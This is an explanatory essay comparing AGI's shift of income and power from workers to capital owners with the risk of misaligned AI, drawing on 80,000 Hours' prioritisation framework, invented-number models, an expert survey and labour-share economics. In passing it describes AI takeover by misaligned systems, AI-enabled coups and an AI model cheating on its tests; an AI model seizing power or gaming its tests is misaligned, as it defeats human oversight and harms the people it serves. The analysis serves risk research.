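# Whether AGI's shift of power from labour to capital is a central AI risk or secondary to alignment

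## What is being compared, and what would make one risk second-order?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The leading AI companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed have two different worries. The first is that the AI stops doing what people want because training gave it aims nobody chose, and it is capable enough to act on them that humanity loses control of its future. The second is that the AI does what its owners want. It keeps accounts, runs warehouses and eventually does the work of government departments, and the people who used to do those jobs lose their pay and the leverage that came from being needed.

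*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that discussion of AI risk has largely centred on deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by misaligned machines. Some writers think the shift of income and bargaining power from workers to the owners of machines (the labour-to-capital shift) is also among the most important risks. Others call it second-order. The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because "second-order" and "a shift of power" can each mean several things.

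### The terms

Definitions of AGI fall roughly into those based on work and those based on cognitive ability. OpenAI's founding charter defines it by work, as do many surveys that ask experts when it will arrive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions against fixed criteria, accepts that work-based definitions measure what society cares about but finds them imprecise about which occupations count, and at what quality, level of supervision and cost. Such definitions also combine a claim about what a machine can do with a claim about whether deploying it would be profitable. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead tests for the core cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, leaves out motor skills, and does not claim to predict automation directly.

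The work-based definition is the useful one for a dispute about wages, because a system could pass every test of reasoning and memory without changing plumbers' pay. It still has to be worded carefully. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey that asked AI researchers two similar-sounding questions. The aggregate forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047, but even odds that labour would be fully automated only by 2116. The forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

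In the narrow sense, alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. Many authors use the word more broadly. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, an aligned system must fit human values as well as human intentions, and the paper's main argument is that the economy needs aligning first. The broad definition has its merits, but it settles by definition whether a shift of power from labour to capital is a separate risk. If an aligned AI must serve everybody, then an AI that loyally enriches forty shareholders is misaligned, and the shift of power it causes is part of the alignment problem. Under the narrow definition, the same AI is aligned and the shift of power remains a separate worry.

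Labour is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is every other productive asset, such as factories, data centres and software, together with the money that buys them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of a barber's shop, where the chair and scissors are capital. If a robot replaces the barber, the part of the price that used to be a wage becomes income for the robot's owner.

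The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to profits, dividends, rents and interest, usually grouped as "capital" (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at about 60% for over a century, while Trammell and Patel say capital's share in the developed world has moved between 20% and 40%. Fortune (2026) reported that the official US figure for labour was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947. The 60% comes from a different dataset, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the divergence between workers' incomes and profits to productivity gains that largely predate the AI boom.

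### Income, political power and human influence

Someone who predicts that AGI will "shift power to capital" may be predicting unequal incomes, rule by a few, or a loss of influence by humans in general. Any of these could happen without the others.

Trammell and Patel are mostly concerned with income. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same and 1 when one person receives everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think it might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and that it would keep rising if the rich saved more and invested better. That would be startlingly unequal, but it might not be a catastrophe. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, the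 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why someone with a million dollars and a nice apartment should care that somebody else owns the Andromeda galaxy. The answer he takes seriously is that enough wealth soon turns into power.

80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a small group of people making all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not meet this definition, because no single government makes all those decisions today. Extreme power concentration is also not closely tied to income. 80,000 Hours accepts that people with no political say might still live better than the very richest do now, if their rulers allowed it. And an official who controlled loyal military AI systems could seize a state before anyone's wages changed.

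*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational collapse, argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. This seems right, and it applies even more to unequal income, which would first have to lead to concentrated power.

Another possibility is that no human ends up in charge, not even billionaires. Kulveit and colleagues call the slow version of this gradual disempowerment: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work of each, without a planned seizure of power. In a milder form, people keep or even increase their wealth while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions, and incomes might be quite equal. In a severe form, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. *Capitalism is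 only the first of our problems* treats inequality between people and AI as a later threat than inequality among people. Mowshowitz raises the same issue with Trammell and Patel's forecast, which assumes that humans will keep owning the capital.

80,000 Hours concedes that the boundary between rule by a few and rule by no one is blurred, since many scenarios would involve some of both. The distinction still matters for choosing a response. A wealth tax directly addresses unequal income, but it does much less for a public that can no longer make anyone collect it.

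### How the debate formed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote an early overview of the subject, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He looked for issues where doing the right thing ahead of time could change the future dramatically and lastingly. He listed six: misaligned AI, power imbalances, the early applications of AI, new life forms such as digital people, policies and norms that might persist through rapid change, and the speed of development itself.

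Karnofsky hardly mentioned workers and owners when he discussed power imbalances. He chiefly meant that a country or coalition with a lead of a few months in AI might, in effect, be centuries ahead in technology. He raised mass unemployment as an example under persistent policies, where he considered whether societies should set up a basic income early, while it may be easier to do. He was "less than convinced", because he doubited that unemployment from technology would prove so large an issue and could not see why the policy would be easier to pass before the problem existed than after.

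The labour-to-capital shift became a subject of its own in essays and papers published from 2024 to 2026. These include *The Intelligence Curse*, a series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine with a chapter on capital and human ambition; *Gradual Disempowerment*; *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar; *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025); the exchange between Trammell and Patel and Mowshowitz; and Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*. By February 2026 the subject had also reached the official literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, classes loss of control as a malfunction and labour market impacts as a systemic risk, in separate sections of its chapter on risks.

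### What "second-order" could mean

A risk might be second-order because it is downstream of another risk, meaning that the other risk causes it. This is the most literal reading of the phrase, but the least plausible one for the labour-to-capital shift, because the shift comes from AI that works, not from misalignment. Butterick cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which benefited some people and harmed others because it worked well, not because it was flawed. AI that replaces accountants would do the same. If anything, misalignment would hinder the shift. 80,000 Hours notes that businesses would deploy less of an AI they could not trust, and that people trying to seize power might hesitate to rely on one that could turn on them.

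Some authors argue that causation runs in the opposite direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how economic and political pressures can worsen misalignment by rewarding rushed deployment, and *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* treats falling employment as an underlying risk factor for alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* instead considers what happens if alignment succeeds. An AGI that reliably obeys would give the people who control it an unparalleled concentration of power, so solving alignment removes one danger but helps make another possible.

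Davidson's comparison of AI takeover with an AI-enabled coup, quoted in a LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration*, is probably the clearest. In a takeover, humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for the group. Both dangers arise from AI's superhuman capabilities, and neither has to result from the other.

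A risk might instead be second-order in the conditional sense that it matters only if people avoid some other risk. Karnofsky uses this sense when he says his remaining issues "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity. This is hard to dispute, since owning shares would matter little to anyone after such a defeat.

The remark applies only to AI takeover, meaning misaligned systems gaining lasting control over humanity, and a great deal of misalignment falls well short of that. An AI model that cheats on its tests is misaligned, but it can still take people's jobs, and those people will still need an income. If the shift of power to capital begins years before any takeover, the harm done in those years is real, and the politics of those years may affect whether a takeover happens at all. The conditional claim therefore establishes that the distribution of power makes no difference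 to the long-run future in worlds where AI takes over, but not how likely a takeover is.

In the remaining sense, a second-order risk is simply a smaller one, with less expected harm (the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be). Karnofsky comes close to claiming this when he says he fears that concern about power imbalances is "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI", though still very important. But that is a complaint about how people divide their attention, and only some of his reasons for putting misalignment first concern the size of the risk. He argues that misaligned AI looks likely by default and that preventing it looks far from straightforward. His other reasons concern what effort can achieve, which is a separate matter from how large a risk is. He thinks wider understanding of misalignment would improve the odds of avoiding it, and he distrusts the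 usual remedies for power imbalances, such as helping a favoured company or country to win, because they can sacrifice caution and provoke rivals.

Karnofsky's order of priorities also depends on his expectation that, if humanity avoids the worst catastrophes, life is more likely to improve than to worsen in the long run. He is very far from confident of this, and he lists authoritarianism among the reasons to doubt it. A reader who thinks lasting rule by a few is both likely and terrible could accept his argument that takeover would make other issues irrelevant and still reject his order of priorities.

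Some arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how. Let *p* be the probability of AI takeover and *q* the probability that, if no takeover happens, a few people gain permanent control. Score takeover at 100 units of harm and permanent rule by a few at 50. The expected harms are then

- from takeover: *p* × 100
- from rule by a few: (1 − *p*) × *q* × 50

The factor (1 − *p*) expresses the conditional sense as a number, because rule by a few can do its damage only if takeover doesn't happen. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%, the expected harm is 10 units from takeover and 13.5 from rule by a few. Rule by a few is then the larger risk, even though it is second-order in the conditional sense and only half as bad when it happens. With *q* and the harm scores unchanged, takeover becomes the larger risk once *p* passes about 13%. When *p* is 40%, the expected harm is 40 units from takeover and 9 from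 rule by a few.

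## How can AI problems be ranked by importance?

The larger of two risks is not always the better one to work on. Rule by a few people might do more expected harm than AI takeover, but working to prevent it could still be a poor use of a career if nobody knows how to do so or if thousands of capable people are already trying. The best-known method that accounts for this compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created it, and 80,000 Hours developed a quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

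### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

A donor would ideally like to know how much good an extra dollar does when it goes to a given problem. That is very hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, splits it into three ratios:

- scale: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
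- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done ÷ extra dollar. The same works for an extra person.

Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that would go away if direct effort doubled. Neglectedness depends only on the resources the problem already receives. An extra $1 million adds 10% to a field's budget of $10 million, but only 0.1% to a budget of $1 billion.

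Problems differ so much on these measures that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming. The scores are rough, so 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two totals differ by at least four points, a factor of a hundred. It treats a gap of three points (about a factor of thirty) or less as closer to a toss-up.

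Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so additional effort has diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from health. In the 2000s, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa could have prevented a death for roughly $300 at today's prices. Organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. As a general rule, 80,000 Hours assumes that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress, so if two problems are otherwise alike but one gets ten times the money, the next dollar does a tenth as much good on the better-funded problem.

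### How long the harm lasts, and which problem comes first

Scale depends on how many people a problem affects, how badly, and for how long. For anyone who counts future generations, duration matters far more than the other two factors. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes a future with one generation per century for 100 million years, or a million generations. In that future, a worldwide dictatorship that collapsed after a hundred years would harm one generation in a million, while a permanent one would harm them all.

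The case for ranking extreme power concentration alongside AI takeover rests heavily on lock-in, meaning a distribution of power so stable that later generations cannot change it. 80,000 Hours thinks lock-in is a real possibility, because rulers with an AI advantage would probably use it to secure their regime. Duration also explains why unemployment, however painful, tends to rank low on such lists unless it leads to something permanent. A reader who cares mainly about people alive today would give twenty years of mass unemployment a lot of weight, and would count the worst possible takeover as the deaths of about eight billion people, without adding the loss of future generations.

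The order in which problems arrive also matters, because an early catastrophe can make later problems irrelevant. There is also more time to learn about later problems, and perhaps better AI to help solve them. 80,000 Hours thinks AI that automates AI research could transform the world "well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk". If so, preventing takeovers and coups is more urgent than protecting wages.

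But the order in which these problems will arrive is far from certain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) his forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also thinks AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners could be only a year or two away, so on his view job losses and the security risks might arrive at about the same time. Even a problem that arrives later may need early action. Tax law, for example, takes years to change, and people who have already grown rich from automation would be well placed to resist the change.

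### Objections to the framework

Multiplying the three ratios gives an estimate of good done per dollar, but they are probably unnecessary where direct evidence exists. A charity that hands out malaria nets can work out what it costs to prevent a death without knowing how much the world spends on malaria. Nobody has comparable figures for research into AI risk, and three rough guesses are easier to inspect than one. They are still guesses, and a numerical score can make them look like measurements.

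More fundamentally, the scores depend on where one problem ends and the next begins. Even if helping any poor person is equally cost-effective, "helping this particular person, who receives no aid" counts as a completely neglected problem and scores far above "reducing poverty". 80,000 Hours concedes that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones.

Who gets counted as working on the problem matters a lot for power concentration. Many people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups already work on concentrated power in general, while 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen who work on the version that AI might cause. It counts only these specialists and adjusts tractability for everyone else's efforts. If competition lawyers and election officials have already taken the most promising steps, doubling the number of specialists will solve less of the problem.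 Counting everyone should in principle give the same answer, but it is easy to enter the small number of specialists and forget the adjustment.

Diminishing returns may also not apply here. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. The fiftieth person in a new field may achieve little alone, because they have few colleagues to build on and no agreed list of questions, but the field might achieve a great deal if it grew to two hundred people. 80,000 Hours also argues that for problems that need a one-off solution, such as a vaccine, the relevant measure is the total effort to date rather than this year's effort. Some alignment research plausibly aims at a solution of this kind.

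Personal fit can easily outweigh differences in rank. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that someone who finds a field completely demotivating will have almost none. A good labour economist should probably not retrain as a machine-learning researcher just because alignment scores a few points higher. Large groups also have reason to spread out, because each person who joins the top-ranked problem makes the next recruit slightly less useful there. It is more useful for them to ask how far the present division of people across problems is from the ideal one.

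### A model of two risks

The sum at the end of the last section becomes more useful in a general form. Let *m* be the chance of catastrophic misalignment, and *c* the chance of extreme power concentration if people avoid that. Let *L_m* and *L_c* be the share of the future's value lost in each case, so that 1 means all of it and 0.5 means half. The expected loss is then

*m* × *L_m* + (1 − *m*) × *c* × *L_c*

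To see what lowering *m* is worth, collect the terms that contain it. The expression becomes *m* × (*L_m* − *c* × *L_c*) + *c* × *L_c*, so each unit taken off *m* saves

*L_m* − *c* × *L_c*

The value of preventing an AI takeover is the loss it would have caused, minus the loss people should still expect from rule by a few afterwards. If rule by a few were certain to follow and as bad as a takeover, solving alignment alone would gain nothing.

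Only one term contains *c*, and each unit taken off *c* saves

(1 − *m*) × *L_c*

Preventing a small group of people from ruling avoids the harm their rule would cause, but this benefit matters only if AI does not take over. The more likely an AI takeover is, the less valuable this work is.

With the invented values *m* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3, *L_m* = 1 and *L_c* = 0.5, the expected loss is 20% of the future's value from takeover plus 12% from rule by a few, or 32% in total. Lowering *m* by one percentage point saves 0.85% of the future's value, while lowering *c* by one point saves 0.4%, so a one-point reduction through alignment is worth about twice as much.

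Accounting for current staffing reverses the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on power concentration, and that a 1% increase in staff on either problem cuts that risk by 1% of its present size. One more person on alignment is a 0.1% increase, which lowers *m* from 0.2 to 0.1998 and saves 0.017% of the future's value. One more person on power concentration is a 2% increase, which lowers *c* from 0.3 to 0.294 and saves 0.24%, about 14 times as much.

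| Invented case | One more person on alignment saves | One more person on power concentration saves | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.2 | 0.017% | 0.24% | Power concentration, about 14 times |
| *m* = 0.9 | 0.077% | 0.030% | Alignment, about 2.5 times |

The percentages are too high to take literally, because no single recruit will save a four-hundredth of the future. Only the ratios between them matter, and these would stay the same even if staff were a thousand times less effective at reducing both risks.

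With *m* at 0.9, alignment ranks higher even though many more people already work on it. There is more takeover risk to remove, and people would benefit from a fair distribution of power in only one world out of ten. When *m* is below about 0.78, the distribution of power ranks higher. A pessimist and a moderate who disagree only about *m* could therefore give a new graduate opposite advice about which problem to work on.

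Power concentration's 14-fold lead comes entirely from the staffing numbers. With equal staff, alignment would be ahead by a factor of about 1.4. The lead also shrinks as the smaller field grows. If *m* and *c* stayed the same, an extra person would do equal good in either field once about 700 people worked on power concentration. Even if *L_c* were only 5%, meaning that rule by a few would reduce the future's value by that much, one more person would still do slightly more good working on power concentration.

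Tractability matters much more. If a given percentage increase in staff reduced power concentration only a fourteenth as much as it reduced misalignment, the two problems would rank equally. That is plausible, because people working on power concentration are still working out what to try. A fourteenfold lead is also only about 2.3 points on the logarithmic scale, which would be a close call by the standard 80,000 Hours applies to its own scores.

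### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that work on one risk can change the other. A would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably obeys, so progress on alignment might raise *c*. With *m* at 0.2 and the other invented numbers as before, alignment work that lowered *m* by one point would do net harm if it raised *c* by more than about 2.1 points. Work to prevent a monopoly could also raise *m*, since helping several developers keep pace with each other might intensify a race in which all of them cut corners on safety. If that work lowered *c* by one point, it would do net harm once it raised *m* by about half a point. One of the main arguments 80,000 Hours lists against working to prevent concentrated power is that such concentration might reduce other AI risks.

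Some work helps with both risks. 80,000 Hours lists alignment audits and better internal security at AI companies as promising ways to stop people from training AI to serve their own interests. An audit that looks for hidden aims in an AI model could find one that emerged by accident or one that an executive put there deliberately. The ranking model has no natural way to count such work, because it assigns each person to one risk.

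The model also treats the two outcomes as mutually exclusive, although a small ruling group could later lose control of its own AI. The model does not include gradual disempowerment.

The chance that income moves from workers to owners is separate from *c*. Someone could think that shift almost certain and still put *c* at 2% because they expect elections and courts to keep working. Someone else could put *c* at 30% and expect most of it to come from military coups that have little to do with wages. If workers' loss of leverage accounts for a third of *c*, preventing that loss entirely would lower *c* from 30% to 20% and, in the first invented case, save 4% of the future's value. That would be a huge gain, but it is only a third of the loss from power concentration in the model. Hardship during the transition barely affects the result, since twenty bad years are a tiny share of a long future.

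### Rankings in practice

80,000 Hours announced in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that it was moving from separate categories to a more unified ranking. In its guide, it now ranks loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, but calls them "nearly tied". It also says the right person might do even more good by pioneering a newer issue such as gradual disempowerment. Neither unemployment nor the labour share has its own entry on the list. Instead, 80,000 Hours treats automation's effect on workers as one of the causes of power concentration.

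80,000 Hours ranks the two problems almost equally, though it estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control and only tens focus on concentration of power, a gap much like the one in the invented example above. If the ranking follows the framework at all closely, this near tie implies that 80,000 Hours thinks power concentration is a good deal smaller as a risk, or harder to reduce, or both. Its profile of the problem suggests that it thinks the risk is harder to reduce. The profile says that nobody knows yet what works, that badly executed plans could backfire, and that for now most people should keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. 80,000 Hours also says it is "pretty sure" that its exact ordering is wrong in at least some ways.

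Amodei sorts the dangers into categories without giving any of them a score. He imagines that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appears, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about:

- the country might have hostile aims of its own
- terrorists might use it to cause destruction
- a dictator or rogue company might use it to seize power
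- it might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth
- the speed of change might destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee

Amodei discusses the economy only after the dangers from hostile AI, terrorists and dictators, assuming people have dealt with those or can set them aside. This resembles the conditional sense of "second-order", but he does not treat the economic danger as minor. He separates job displacement from what he calls economic concentration of power, where a few people become rich enough to control government policy and ordinary citizens lose the leverage they had from being needed. He considers this concentration a form of disempowerment distinct from conquest by AI and coercion by a state. He explicitly compares only two of the categories, saying that people should probably worry substantially more about AI as a tool for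 seizing power than about small groups using it for destruction.

AI companies' formal safety frameworks are narrower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. It had no threshold for job losses or the concentration of power. One reason may be that such frameworks govern what a company does with a particular model. Testing one model can show whether it gives useful help with a weapon, but not what happens to wages when thousands of firms adopt many models at once.

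*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how experts compare the two dangers. The researchers surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, participants saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

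| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |

Participants expected every risk to be less severe when they assumed some effort to reduce it, so the business-as-usual figure for inequality and unemployment must be above the 11% in the last column. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

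On their face, the survey's estimates for the two risks are about level, with power slightly ahead. But the percentages cannot stand in for *m* and *c*. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. The financial threshold is low for a risk that affects whole economies. 80,000 Hours puts the damage from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The estimates also run only to 2030, which leaves out most of what could make either danger permanent.

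The categories don't match the two risks either. They come from an MIT database of AI risks, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, uses the same definitions. "Power centralization" includes any concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly distributed benefits, which is far broader than a few people making all the important decisions. "Inequality & unemployment" covers lost jobs and worse jobs, and "loss of human agency" includes handing key decisions to AI. The labour-to-capital shift could fall under any of the three. Misalignment is also split across categories, because "dangerous capabilities", the category most likely to cause catastrophe at 21.5%, includes mass harm by misaligned systems.

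Participants' estimates for individual risks cannot be added together to get the overall chance of catastrophe. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

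The survey gives little evidence about where effort would do most good. The estimate for misalignment fell by nearly half when participants assumed pragmatic efforts, and the estimate for power centralisation by about two-fifths, which might suggest that misalignment is a little easier to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability directly, and they caution that their design cannot separate it from other explanations, such as efforts already under way. They also note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Misalignment and power centralisation were among the risks on which participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, since neither has a historical record for estimating how often it happens.

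## Would AGI move income from workers to the owners of capital?

Machines have taken over people's work since the Industrial Revolution, yet wages have risen enormously. The usual explanation is that the machines still needed people to use them, just as a carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As people accumulated capital, firms ran short of workers to use it, so they bid wages up, and each extra machine earned its owner less than the one before.

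If machines can do every task, a firm that is short of workers can buy machines instead. Robots can build the robots too, so capital can keep growing without running into a shortage of workers. The economist Philip Trammell, writing for the research group Forethought in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), lists six well-known models of automation and growth. In all of them, the labour share falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough. Trammell thinks the models are probably right about the long run but reach this result too quickly. Other economists doubt the result, or doubt that it describes any period worth planning for.

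### The elasticity of substitution

How much income moves depends on how readily firms replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, which is an elasticity of about 2.

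The standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution is

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital gets. If each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

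When σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, the two are gross complements, and more capital per worker lowers capital's share of income. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and more capital per worker raises capital's share.

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and capital gets about 6% of income. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises by a factor of √10, to 2.1, and capital gets about 68%.

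| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Output | Wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | × 1.6 | × 2.4 | × 0.24 |
| 1 | 40% | × 2.5 | × 2.5 | × 2.5 |
| 2 | 68% | × 3.5 | × 1.9 | × 5.9 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | × 4.6 | unchanged | × 10 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, labour's share falls from 60% to 32%, but wages still nearly double. Extra capital fails to raise pay only when the two are perfect substitutes. A falling labour share and falling wages are therefore different predictions, which people arguing about "what happens to workers" often confuse.

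In this formula, extra capital can never reduce wages, but it can in models with a third input. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as separate from ordinary capital, such as buildings. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share of income when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers wages only when it exceeds about 3. This is probably because AI and human workers share the same stock of ordinary capital, and AI that is a very close substitute for workers leaves them with less of it.

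### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This can widen income inequality indefinitely only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, and Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong to believe they are. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. And if capital could already produce growth without labour, better technology should have made growth accelerate, but frontier economies have grown at a roughly steady rate.

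They then argue that AI will make Piketty's assumption true. This doesn't contradict the 2,419 estimates, which describe past machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how the assumption could become true even when tasks complement each other, as designing and building a house do. Adding capital to tasks that machines already do tends to lower capital's share, because spending moves towards the tasks that still need people. But if machines keep taking over new tasks, this outweighs the shift in spending and capital's share rises, until at full automation production depends entirely on capital.

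Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could produce every good or a close substitute for it. People might still work, possibly for high wages, but nearly all income would go to owners of capital.

The effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. US wealth has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, against 0.42 for income. If everybody's wealth were in the same index fund and all income came from capital, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the income Gini would also rise to about 0.75. In fact, the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and inexpensive homes don't help build or run AI. Shares are more useful but far less evenly spread, with the richest 1% of American households owning 54% of publicly traded shares and the bottom half owning 1%.

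This is why Trammell and Patel expect the income Gini to rise above 0.75. Their figure of 0.95 for where it might settle is an illustration, not a model result.

They doubt wealth inequality would settle at all, because people save at different rates. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. A family that reinvests 90% of its income grows 18% richer each year, and a family that reinvests half grows 10% richer. If they start with equal wealth, the first is about eight times as rich as the second after thirty years. Today such gaps partly correct themselves because accumulating capital lowers returns and raises wages, but under full automation they would keep widening.

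Returns also differ between investors, because large ones can buy into private companies that small ones cannot, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This part of the argument looks weaker than the rest. In a June 2026 discussion with Patel, Trammell himself guessed that it would become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. Anthropic did so in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever.

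The same reasoning applies between countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because they could import equipment and techniques and put underused workers to work with them. If workers no longer mattered to production, poor countries could not catch up this way, and a country's relative income would depend on the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only around 5% of world income. Young people would face a similar problem, because they now build wealth by saving from their wages. Without significant wages, they would depend on what their parents left them.

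All this assumes that humans will still own the capital, which Zvi Mowshowitz disputes. If they do, the argument about inequality seems sound as long as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Most of the economists' objections are about whether it would.

### Would people keep paying for people?

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects AI to make most goods cheap, as happened with food. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects spending to shift in the same way to what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. This sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters as well as artists.

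Current spending patterns offer some evidence for this. In 2022, US households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the multiple was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. Telling bidders that a print was one of a kind rather than one of many raised the value of human-made work by 44%, but of AI-generated work by only 21%.

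Trammell accepts that even a mild taste for human work could, in principle, keep the labour share high. He gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

where *K* is now the amount of machine-made goods they consume and *L* the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. Hold *L* at 1 and let prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to the buyer. When *K* is 1, 91% of spending goes on machine-made goods. When *K* is 5, the figure is 48%, and when *K* is 10 it is about 1%. By then people have so much of what machines make that more of it is nearly worthless, while an hour with a good teacher is worth what it always was.

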